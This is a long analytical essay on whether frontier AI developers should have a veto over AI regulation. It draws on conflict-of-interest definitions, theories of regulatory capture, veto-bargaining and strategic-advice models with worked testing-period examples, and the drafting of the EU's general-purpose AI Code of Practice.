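# Should frontier AI companies have a veto over the rules that bind them? Conflict of interest, regulatory capture and how governments consult industry

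## What it means to consult an industry, and what it means to give it a veto

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of them warn that their products could do grave harm, and they are also among the main advisers to the governments that write the rules. According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the White House in September 2026 that the technology "has very real risks". The same article reports that he and other executives signed a voluntary accord that day, and that President Trump promised to consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord.

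Hardly anyone proposes that officials write rules for an industry without talking to it, and the dispute is over how far the industry's participation should go. Reiss (2014), in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, pointed out that a hostile relationship has drawbacks too, and that close ties can give an agency better information, improve compliance and head off unintended consequences. This applies especially to AI, where the companies hold much of the technical knowledge. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 17 policy experts about industry influence in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, also called some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

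### Degrees of say

A government can give an industry more or less say, roughly in this order:

1. Open comment. A US agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send in objections, and the agency then decides.
2. Privileged meetings. Executives put their case to a minister or legislator in private, where their critics cannot hear it or answer it.
3. Joint drafting. An agency seats companies, unions and consumer groups on a committee with its own officials, and together they write a draft.
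4. Industry drafts that government approves. An industry-funded body writes the reliability standards for the North American power grid, and in the United States a federal commission accepts them or sends them back.
5. Required consent. A US marketing order, which can limit how much of a crop reaches the market, takes effect only if enough of the growers (usually two-thirds) vote for it.
6. Full self-regulation. Hollywood's trade association rates films for age, and no public body has to approve the ratings.

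Consultation, strictly speaking, means that officials hear from firms before making a rule and then decide for themselves. Every arrangement down to joint drafting fits that description, at least on paper. Once the industry drafts the rule, the government can only approve or reject it, and how useful the power to reject is depends on whether the government could write a decent rule without help. Despite its name, a self-regulatory organisation also belongs at this point, because it is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision.

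The order is only rough. A private meeting with the right legislator may give a company more influence than a seat on a drafting committee, and it is much harder for outsiders to see. Thirteen of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named direct advocacy, such as lobbying, as a channel that AI companies use. The same paper cites a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, with 85 percent of them hired by industry organisations. A company's influence also depends on who else takes part. *Capture of independent sectoral regulators*, published by the British think tank Policy Exchange, recommends settlements that an industry negotiates directly with its customers while the regulator observes, as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has arranged. Firms then have a large part in writing the terms, but they have to negotiate them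 with the people who pay.

### Vetoes and the backstop

An industry has a formal veto when a rule cannot legally take effect unless the regulated firms, or a set share of them, consent. The growers have one, but no AI law yet seems to give developers anything similar. Critics of the AI companies usually mean a de facto veto, where the firms have no legal power to block a rule but in practice officials drop or soften it when the firms object.

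Whether a refusal blocks anything depends on the backstop, meaning what the government can impose if the firms refuse to agree. Suppose a draft rule would cost a company 10 units. If the company refuses to sign, the government could impose a harsher rule that would cost it 30, and the company puts the chance of that at one in two. Refusing then has an expected cost of 15, so a company that cares only about cost will sign. If the chance falls to one in five, the expected cost of refusing falls to 6, and the company will reject the draft or, more likely, signal that it would sign something cheaper. In general, such a company accepts a rule of cost *c* only if *c* is less than *p* × *b*, where *b* is the cost of the backstop and *p* is the chance that the government imposes it, so when *p* is zero the company can refuse any rule that costs it money.

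The model is crude, because real companies also care about reputation, lawsuits and what their rivals sign. But it does explain why the legal form of an arrangement is a poor guide to how much power it gives companies. Growers who vote down a marketing order have a strong veto, because without the order they go back to selling as they did before. A firm with the same right of refusal would have much less power if a regulator could immediately impose its own version. A government that asks for voluntary signatures with no statute to fall back on has given companies something close to a veto, perhaps without intending to. Speed matters too, because the threat of a law that would take three years to pass and survive the courts puts little pressure on a company that replaces its models every few months.

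A de facto veto is harder to identify than a formal one, because officials who drop a rule after companies object may have reasons other than industry pressure. The companies may have found a real flaw in the draft, voters may have lost interest, or a rival faction in the government may have won an unrelated argument. Telling these explanations apart takes evidence about what the officials would have done without that pressure.

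### Conflict of interest

Saying that someone has a conflict of interest describes their situation and leaves open whether they are honest, though people in business often hear it as an accusation. The philosopher Michael Davis, in *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, says a conflict exists when someone has to exercise judgement on another's behalf and has some tie or interest that makes correct judgement less likely. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which deals with doctors and medical researchers, defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of a secondary interest (usually money) unduly influencing a primary one (the patient's welfare, say). The conflict exists whether or not the influence occurs.

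The National Academies considered looking at the person's motives or at the quality of the decision instead, and rejected both approaches. Outsiders can seldom establish motives reliably, and a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Most of the people a decision affects cannot assess it, and the experts who could may do so only after the damage is done. People may also reasonably distrust even a sound decision if the person who made it stood to gain.

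So a developer's sincerity does not remove its conflict of interest. AI executives disagree about the danger. Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on leading firms to slow down, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang played down the worry about runaway systems. Each runs a company whose profits depend on the rules, and each would have the same conflict if asked to settle those rules for everybody else.

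The words "on another's behalf" matter here, though, because a company that files a comment on a proposed rule speaks for itself, and everyone who reads the comment knows it. It owes the public honesty, but nobody has entrusted it with the public's decision. That changes as the company moves down the list and gains more say over the rule. Once it drafts the text that will bind its competitors and protect strangers, or once the rule needs its signature, it is exercising a judgement that officials would otherwise owe to the public, and its stake in the outcome becomes a conflict of interest in the full sense. Officials can have a conflict of interest at any stage, for instance if they hope for a job at the company they are regulating.

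### Regulatory capture

A conflict of interest is a risk, and regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own purposes, is one way that risk comes true. People have long suspected industries of doing this. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised the railways. He wrote that "the part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it", because he thought such a commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older.

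In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein proposed that regulatory commissions have a life cycle of four phases: gestation, youth, maturity (which he called a "process of devitalization") and old age. As an agency ages, it loses its initial general political support and the regulated industry captures it. In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014), the judge and legal scholar Posner argued that the biological comparison is misleading, because living things decline even when nothing attacks them, whereas the firms that Bernstein's agencies regulate conquer them. Posner uses "capture" only for that kind of conquest, not for a law that the legislature always meant to favour the industry.

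Bernstein's theory has not held up well when tested. *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* covers eight agencies over their entire lifetimes, and they did not necessarily lose political support or become more captured as they aged. In Weingast's (1978) model, producers come to dominate an agency when its issue stops affecting how most voters choose between candidates, and the agency can recover if voters start to care again. On this account, an AI regulator of any age would be at risk of capture whenever the public stopped paying attention.

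The economist George Stigler went further in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". On this view, an agency need not decay to serve the industry, because the industry got what it wanted at the start. (The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.) Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, fix prices, hinder substitutes for its product or keep out new competitors.

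Stigler thought control of entry was especially valuable to an industry because existing firms have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracts, but keep the gain from a barrier that shuts newcomers out. By his figures, US oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such arrangements because they cannot vote on every question and must leave wide discretion to representatives.

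Stigler also tried to measure the effect. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which competed with the railways. He found that limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result for rail hauls suggests that the railways influenced the limits, but the result for roads is weaker evidence, since a legislature that cared only about the public would also have kept heavy trucks off weak roads, as Stigler recognised.

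This gap between who benefits and who caused the benefit is the main concern of Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who searches for winners will find some. Carpenter, a political scientist, and Moss, a historian of economic policy, define capture as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A critic who alleges it should do three things:

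- set out an account of the public interest that opponents could argue with and show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to bring about the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Olney's letter does not meet this standard, because it records only what one interested lawyer expected. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which the two editors regard as perhaps the best American example of capture, lacks sufficient proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the result. The editors accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases, but they think it is much more common to find capture where there is none.

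They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Under weak capture, industry pressure has reduced a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. An AI safety law that companies have watered down could be weakly captured and still worth passing.

### Weaker rules, or stricter ones

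Capture can make rules stricter or looser. Stigler's examples were mostly of rules that shut out rivals, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. They think people in recent decades have mostly been alarmed by "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement made less strict or less costly than would be best for the public.

AI companies are accused both of keeping regulation weak and of using it to entrench themselves. The experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues in 2024 worried chiefly about missing or weak regulation, and 15 of the 17 said that the industry shapes which problems policymakers discuss. These experts, who came from universities, government and civil society, were reporting their perceptions of the industry's influence, which fall short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss ask for. By contrast, *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that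 laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents, because the largest firms are likely to shape them, and that general law on fraud, contract and injury would serve better. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter commentary, argues that the developers' 2026 safety campaign would favor incumbents by imposing compliance costs that only the biggest companies could absorb.

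That last charge may be right about the costs, but that would not show that the safety campaign is a pretext. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar inference about US limits on cotton dust in factories. Large firms stopped trying to change the limits once they had complied, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they liked the barrier to newcomers. Inertia, public support for the limits, or a political system that makes any rule hard to change would also explain why the firms stopped. A costly safety rule can protect incumbents and still be justified if the danger is real and a small developer could cause it as easily as a large one.

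Accusations of capture can themselves be a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues question whether some people who make them about AI are sincere, since companies that would prefer no rules benefit when the public sees every rule as rigged. Carpenter and Moss had noticed the same habit among critics of regulation generally, who tend to move quickly from alleging capture to demanding that the government abandon the policy. If the industry had used its influence to weaken the policy, abandoning it gives the industry the rest of what it wanted.

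## The argument against a veto, and the best case for one

Proving capture takes evidence about how a particular rule came to be. The argument against giving frontier developers a veto needs much less, because it concerns what any firm in their position would tend to do with a power to refuse, however honest its executives are. It has four premises:

1. A safety rule costs the firms money, while much of the harm it would prevent falls on other people.
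2. A veto protects the status quo, which for frontier AI is roughly no rule.
3. The firms do not answer to the people they put at risk.
4. Firms can use their consent against their rivals.

All four need some qualifying.

### Who pays for a rule, and who pays without one

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* warns of a "race to the bottom", in which some companies cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the harm. Companies do pay for part of that harm, though. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, disputes the idea that developers work in a legal vacuum. She points out that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to them, and that several judges have found early suits against them viable. Liability works best when a court can trace an injury to one product and the company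 can afford the damages. It does much less about disasters, the main target of rules for frontier models, because the money comes too late and the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

An industry can have selfish reasons to want safety, because a disaster at one company can ruin business for the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear firms set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each firm inspect the others' plants. According to *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), whose author sits on the institute's advisory board, the firms saw that one bad operator would destroy public confidence in all of them.

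If a rule delays a useful model, the company loses revenue, but the people who would have used the model lose something too. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". A disinterested official could reach the same view about a particular rule. But Altman's company collects a large share of the benefits and a small share of the bad things, so one would expect it to strike the balance in the wrong place even when it is trying to be fair. The premise holds, but the gap between a firm's preferred rule and the public's varies from harm to harm, and a lot depends on its size.

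### What a refusal can block

Suppose a government is setting a rule on how long outside testers get with a model before its release. With no rule, they get 0 days. The best period for the public, counting the benefits delayed as well as the harm avoided, is 90 days. The firm would choose 10, since a little testing catches embarrassing faults, and it dislikes going over or under that number equally, so 15 days is as bad for it as 5. If the firm has a veto, it will accept any rule up to 20 days, because 20 is no further from its ideal than the 0 days it would get by refusing. It will refuse anything longer, so a government that wants 90 days can get at most 20.

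In general, such a firm accepts at most twice what it wants, so its veto blocks the best rule whenever it wants less than half of what the public needs.

Economists call this veto bargaining. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, credit the basic version to a 1978 article by Romer and Rosenthal, and ask what happens when the proposer does not know the other side's ideal. An offer of 20 days is then risky, because a firm whose ideal is 8 would refuse it and leave the public with nothing. They prove that in some circumstances the proposer does best to let the other side pick anything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal. This holds, for instance, if stricter ideals are steadily less likely than laxer ones across that range. In the example, the government would offer any period from 0 to 90 days and the firm would pick 10, so the public would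 lose another 10 days because the government does not know the firm's ideal.

Now suppose six firms each have a veto. Their ideals are 60, 45, 30, 20, 10 and 0 days, and the most they will accept is 120, 90, 60, 40, 20 and 0 days, respectively. No rule passes, because the last firm rejects any rule, even though the other five would accept one. If a rule needs the consent of only some of the firms, the result depends heavily on how many.

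| Firms that must consent | Longest testing period that can pass |
|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 120 days |
| 2 of 6 | 90 days |
| 3 of 6 | 60 days |
| 4 of 6 | 40 days |
| 5 of 6 | 20 days |
| 6 of 6 | 0 days |

A US marketing order usually needs a two-thirds vote of growers. Under that rule, four of the six firms would have to agree, and the limit would be 40 days.

A credible backstop raises these limits. Suppose the firm with an ideal of 10 days thinks there is an even chance that the government will respond to a refusal by imposing 90, and its losses rise in proportion to the distance from its ideal. Refusing then leaves it 45 days from its ideal on average (10 days away half the time and 80 days away the other half), so it will accept up to 55 days.

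The real status quo may not be equivalent to 0, because the liability law that Khan describes makes skipping tests riskier even though it sets no testing period. The government can also act without a settled rule. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that fears about cyberattacks pushed the Trump administration into "improvised regulation" twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company that blocks a general rule may therefore get an unpredictable order instead, which gives it some reason to consent.

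Starting from a strict rule would not remove the problem either. Suppose the government had set the period at 90 days before the firms gained a veto. If more capable models then made 150 days necessary, every firm that wanted less than 90 would refuse the change, and the rule would stay at 90 while the danger grew. Because the field moves so quickly, even a veto that covered only amendments would be very valuable to the firms.

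### Accountability and rivals

In April 2026 the news site Semafor asked three people about industry influence for Chalfant's *AI titans influencing regulation* (2026). One of them, Jeff Hauser, runs the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. He argues that American corporations exist to enrich their shareholders, who in the AI industry include foreign sovereign wealth funds, so nobody should mistake them for guardians of the public interest. "AI companies should be the subjects of regulation, rather than its author," he says. But he also wants the government to collect as much information as possible from them, so his argument is against letting companies write the rules, not against consulting them.

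Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, makes the weaker claim in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies that profit from a product "should not be the only actors" deciding how much risk society accepts. Taken literally, that would rule out full self-regulation but, unlike Hauser's position, would still allow a veto that firms shared with the government.

Kartik and colleagues open with examples of accepted vetoes, such as presidents vetoing bills and courts striking down laws. But presidents and judges hold their vetoes under a constitution and owe their judgement to the public, whereas company directors owe theirs mainly to the company. A better argument for a company veto is that governments are not very accountable either. Khan, who opposes self-regulation, also thinks that campaign money has distorted Congress and that the executive branch no longer enforces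 the law against wealthy interests. People outside the United States who would suffer from an American company's failure cannot vote for the American government. These points weaken the contrast between companies and governments, but they are not a reason to give companies a veto, which would leave people abroad with two decision-makers they cannot remove.

Whether firms can use a veto to hurt their rivals depends on the voting rule. If every firm has a veto, each can refuse a rule aimed at it, but it can also trade its consent for, say, an exemption for its own type of model. If four of six firms are enough, those with ideal testing periods of 60, 45, 30 and 20 days can impose 40 days on the other two. The firms that would have tested for 45 or 60 days anyway give up nothing, while their competitors lose more than a month. The public gains, since 40 days is closer than 0 to its ideal of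 90. But the same four firms could just as easily impose a costly certificate that made nobody safer.

Joint consent also requires competitors to agree on how fast to go, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Khan notes that Amodei's plan for the companies to slow down together would need an antitrust exemption. But companies can lobby against their rivals without a veto, so this premise matters less than the others. The argument rests mainly on two claims, that firms want less protection than the public does and that a refusal leaves the public with even less. Neither claim is a reason not to listen to the firms.

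### The case from expertise

The other two contributors to the Semafor debate defended a large role for industry. Vivek Chilukuri, who leads the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that governments are so far behind that "they often don't know what questions to ask". Chilukuri argued that the companies know things that outsiders don't about emerging capabilities, new training methods and how well safety evaluations work, and that rules ignoring this knowledge would fail at best and do harm at worst. Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI has ties to the industry-backed political fund Leading the Future, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length.

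Chilukuri and Leamer both argue for including industry in discussions about the rules, and Leamer would also include academics, government and voters. Neither asked for a veto. Justifying anything like one would also require a reason to think that firms' knowledge gets lost when they only advise, so that the public would do better to let them decide. Economists have such a reason, and it is better than most critics of the industry acknowledge.

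*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something the decision-maker does not and whose interests differ somewhat from the decision-maker's. Applied to testing, the right period could be anything from 0 to 180 days, with every length equally likely, and only the firm knows which. Officials want to set the right period, while the firm wants one 9 days shorter, and the officials know this. For each side, the harm from a miss grows with its square, so missing its preferred period by 20 days is four times as bad as missing it by 10. The firm can give any advice without penalty, and the officials cannot check it.

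The officials cannot just believe the firm, because it would then name a figure 9 days too low. If they added 9 days to its figure, it would name one 18 days too low, and so on. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) gives the general argument that if advice revealed everything the adviser knew, the decision-maker would always do what suited the decision-maker, and the adviser would then gain by recommending something else.

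The firm can still credibly report which of a few broad ranges the right answer falls in, because naming the wrong range would move the officials' decision further than it wants. If the firm wants 9 days fewer than the right answer, there are three ranges: 0 to 96 days, 96 to 156, and 156 to 180. The officials then choose the middle of the reported range, which is 48, 126 or 168. Suppose the right answer is exactly 156. The firm would like 147, which is 21 days from both 126 and 168, so it doesn't mind which of the two ranges it reports. If the right answer is a little higher, it prefers 168, and if a little lower, 126, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

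The grades are narrow at the strict end and wide at the lax end, and the same pattern holds for industry advice generally. Officials learn little when a firm says that a short test will do, because the firm would like that to be true. But they can take a firm almost at its word when it says that its product needs nearly six months of testing, because it is speaking against its interest.

For the general case, divide every number of days by 180, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the firm's bias, *b*, is 9/180, or 0.05. (This *b* has nothing to do with the cost of a backstop.) Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the arithmetic. For the firm to be indifferent at each boundary, each grade must be 4*b* longer than the one next to it, which here is 36 days. Even if the shortest grade has no length at all, *N* grades that grow in such steps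 take up 2 × *N* × (*N* − 1) × *b* of the scale. So *N* grades are possible only if

2 × *N* × (*N* − 1) × *b* < 1.

At *b* = 0.05 the left side is 0.6 for three grades and 1.2 for four, so the advice can have at most three. With the largest possible *N*, the officials' expected loss (the average of the squared miss) is

1 / (12 × *N*²) + *b*² × (*N*² − 1) / 3.

That comes to about 0.016 here, against 1/12, or 0.083, if they had no advice and always chose the midpoint.

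The economist Wouter Dessein, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), compared asking the expert with letting the expert decide. A firm that sets the testing period itself uses everything it knows and misses by 9 days every time. The expected loss is *b*², or 0.0025, which is less than a sixth of the loss from asking for advice. Letting the firm decide gives a smaller loss whenever the bias is small enough to allow two or more grades, because the second term in the formula is then at least *b*² by itself. Once *b* reaches 0.25, advice carries no information and the officials' expected loss is 1/12. Letting the firm decide still gives a smaller loss until *b* passes about 0.29, where *b*² equals 1/12.

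*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) uses biases of 1/40 and 1/9, which are 4.5 and 20 days on this scale. The table also includes other biases. The typical miss is the square root of the expected loss, converted to days.

| Firm's bias | Grades in its advice | Typical miss if officials decide on its advice | Typical miss if the firm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 days | 4 | 16 days | 4.5 days |
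| 9 days | 3 | 23 days | 9 days |
| 20 days | 2 | 33 days | 20 days |
| 45 days | 1 (no information) | 52 days | 45 days |
| 80 days | 1 (no information) | 52 days | 80 days |

The last row shows the firm from the blocking example, which wanted 10 days when 90 were best. Officials would do better to ignore that firm and guess. But even if a firm wanted the period to be 50 days too short, the public would be better off if the firm chose than if officials asked it and then decided.

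### How far the expertise argument reaches

That result does not support a veto, because a firm that chooses a rule puts its knowledge into it, while a firm that refuses one leaves the status quo in place. Suppose the right period is 90 days. The firm with a 9-day bias would prefer 81 days and accept anything up to 162. Its veto would stop the right rule only if the right period were under 18 days, which is unlikely. A veto is close to harmless when interests nearly coincide, but then the firm hardly needs one. If interests diverge widely, a veto does a lot of damage, and the case for deferring to the firm no longer holds. At most, expertise is a reason to let a trustworthy industry draft rules.

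Even on Dessein's account, the government has good reason to keep the right to reject the draft. Dessein found that a decision-maker who keeps a veto over the expert's choice is usually worse off than one who delegates the choice completely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. For AI, the extreme case is the one that worries people. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, also argued that Dessein's result does not hold in a more reasonable model.

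The break-even bias is also about 0.29 of the range the officials consider possible, so it shrinks as they learn more. It is 52 days when the range is 180, and would fall to 17 if government testers could narrow the range to 60. Chilukuri's own remedy was to narrow the expertise gap between government and industry, which would take time. It would also reduce the number of cases in which deferring to industry is the better choice.

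Officials can also consult more than one adviser. Krishna and Morgan studied two experts who know the same facts and speak in turn, in public. If both want to pull the decision the same way, the decision-maker might as well consult only the less biased one. If they pull in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, provided that at least one of them is not an extremist. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with rebuttals can lead the experts to reveal everything they know. So a hearing with six developers who all want shorter tests may be little more useful than a hearing with one of them. It would be much more useful to include someone equally knowledgeable who wants longer tests, perhaps an insurer, an independent safety laboratory, or a rival developer that stands to gain from a strict rule.

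The assumption that both experts know the same facts matters, because real companies know different things about different models. Officials would therefore learn something from a second developer even if it had the same bias as the first.

Crawford and Sobel's model leaves out other things that bear on AI, and they don't all point the same way:

- Officials may not know a firm's bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, note that when the conflict of interest depends on facts only the expert can see, either advice or deference can come out ahead.
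- The firm may not know the right answer either. Developers often discover what a model can do after they have built it, and deferring to someone who is also guessing saves much less.
- Governments can demand documents, test models themselves and punish false statements. All of these make advice more reliable than the costless, uncheckable kind in the model.
- A squared miss treats a period 40 days too short as no worse than one 40 days too long. If the short test lets through a model that causes a catastrophe, that is badly wrong, and a bias towards short tests costs far more than *b*².

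Participants in lab experiments are also more candid than the theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof had participants play managers and workers. Only the worker could see which of four situations had arisen. In three of them both players preferred the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The manager could either listen to the worker and then decide, or let the worker choose, with the option of ruling out some projects first. Workers almost always told the truth when interests coincided and distorted it when they conflicted, so their messages carried more information than simpler versions of the theory allow. Managers often kept the decision, and when they did hand it over, they set tighter limits the more likely a conflict was.

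By the paper's calculation, a manager who delegates should give the worker complete freedom only if the chance of conflict is below 30 percent. If the chance is somewhat higher, the manager does best to rule out the project that would be worst in a conflict and let the worker choose among the rest. A legislature can do something similar by setting a minimum in the statute and letting the industry work out the details above it. But participants in an experiment have less at stake than companies do, and they don't have lobbyists.

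In all of these models, officials give the expert influence and can take it back. But a government that defers to firms because it knows too little may never learn enough to stop. Dickinson names rapid innovation, industry's information advantage and the concentration of resources in a few firms as conditions that make capture more likely, and the first two are also what make the firms' advice so valuable.

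### Bad rules and bad governments

Some defenders of industry worry less about lost information than about the rules governments would write without it. Leamer predicted a regime "that is obsolete before the ink is even dry". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission who now writes for the Brookings Institution, supports regulation but sees the same danger. He conceded in *Governing the AI Transition* (2026) that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today", but held that having no rules lets companies act in their own interest. A commentary in City Journal instead recommends self-regulation as the most likely route to sensible measures.

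A veto would stop some foolish rules, but firms decide whether to use it by looking at what a rule costs them, which is a poor guide to whether the rule is foolish. The firm that wants 10 days would veto both a misguided 150-day rule and a well-judged 90-day one. It would also accept a pointless rule that cost it nothing. Review dates, expiry clauses and a duty on officials to answer technical objections in writing address officials' ignorance more directly and leave the decision with them. These measures are slow, however, and a bad rule can do a good deal of damage before its review date.

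Another argument for a veto is distrust of government. An official who can hold up a release could use that power to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to favour one that had paid for a campaign. Improvised orders like those of summer 2026 make this easier, because there is no rule to check the official's decision against. But a collective veto over general rules is poor protection against such abuse. A company that fears reprisals may also depend on the government for contracts and export permission, which would leave it unable to refuse consent, while a company on good terms with the government can refuse safely. A mistreated company needs published criteria, a deadline for the official's decision and a right to challenge an adverse order in court. These would protect it from a particular order while leaving the rules in place for everyone else.

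Other industries can capture an AI regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI threatens. All of them would try to influence a regulator with broad powers over AI, and some would present rules that protect their incomes as safety measures. A veto for developers would block such rules, but it would also block justified ones. The framework also accepts that AI firms could gain great influence over regulators.

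A narrow mandate seems a better defence against capture. If an agency may only set tests for the most capable models, and only for catastrophic harm, teachers' unions and law firms have little to gain from capturing it. But such an agency can do nothing about jobs, discrimination or competition, which many people care about more.

### When the companies ask for rules

AI company leaders' support for regulation may not make a veto safe, because they disagree about who should decide. Axios found that by July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Amodei favours a federal agency that can block a release, like the one that certifies aircraft, while Hassabis prefers a body modelled on the securities industry's self-regulator. Critics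 quoted by Fortune (2026) called Hassabis's plan self-serving and open to conflicts of interest.

A company's request for strict rules deserves some credit because the grades in Crawford and Sobel's model are narrow at the strict end. It deserves less if the rules would hurt the company's rivals more than the company. A Los Angeles Times column on regulation takes the harsher view that the industry welcomes regulation "as long as it's regulation it has designed". Even if that is unfair to some executives, it suggests that a veto would matter when the details of a rule are decided. Companies that agree on outside testing in principle can still refuse every specific testing period, as five of the six firms in the blocking example would refuse any longer than 90 days. A company that sincerely wants binding rules gives up little by letting the government make them. Amodei's proposal, the strictest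 of the three, would give the government the power to block.

The nuclear industry is the most attractive precedent for trusting AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times article on nuclear power, peer review worked because the industry had the best experts, and inspectors who do not know what to look for can be worse than useless. But the industry's institute was responsible for learning about risks and spreading good practice, and the article treats binding rules and penalties as a separate function. The article also argues that industries regulate themselves well when they fear disaster and expect the government to step in if they fail, and that the US government seems to have lost the ability to do so credibly. If so, AI companies could copy the institute and still lack the pressure that made it work.

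Wheeler thinks governments should accept the companies' offer of common standards but make the standards enforceable. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, and Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler called the proposal "obviously self-serving" but argued that governments can ask for something in return, because the companies want one set of standards to avoid conflicting national rules that would split their market.

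Wheeler would attach two conditions. Governments and civil society must help write the standards, and the result must be enforceable, since voluntary compliance makes it "only a suggestion, not a standard". The standards would have to cover both how the companies' systems connect and how the companies behave, including whether they give competitors access to computing power and submit to audits. Wheeler suspects that companies would rather settle only the technical questions, which would solve their own problem and let governments appear to be acting. The model is international finance, where countries that ignore the G7's standards on money laundering risk being blacklisted and national regulators enforce the Basel III capital rules on banks.

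The article discloses that Google and Meta fund Brookings, but its recommendations hardly favor either company. Wheeler has since applied the same test to Washington, arguing in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the September accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

Both of the financial examples were backed by governments that could hurt those who stayed out. Wheeler's conditions need the same backing, because a company that offered to help write technical standards may lose interest once the standards cover its treatment of competitors. Wheeler does not say what the G7 should do if the companies then withdraw the offer. Unless the governments are ready to go ahead without them, the companies can still refuse the two conditions that make the plan worth having.

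## The EU Code of Practice: rules that needed the companies' signatures

The European Union faced a version of this problem in 2024 and 2025. Its AI law was binding, but it left the detailed instructions for following the law to a voluntary code that officials badly wanted the largest developers to sign.

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Lawmakers first meant it to cover only particular uses of AI, and added the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must now document how they built it, summarise the content they trained it on and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, have further duties under Article 55. They must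 test their models, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Article 55 does not specify which risks count, how often a company must look for them, or whether anyone outside the company must check. Article 56 provides for a code of practice to fill such gaps. A developer can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act, although this is not conclusive proof. Much of what the law would require in practice therefore depended on the Code's wording.

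### Who wrote it and who got a hearing

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had 13 outside experts draft the code. They served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside the companies. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Commission's AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, "including absence of financial interests". About 1,000 participants could comment. The office received 427 submissions before drafting began and 354 on the first draft, and the experts' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 336 on the second.

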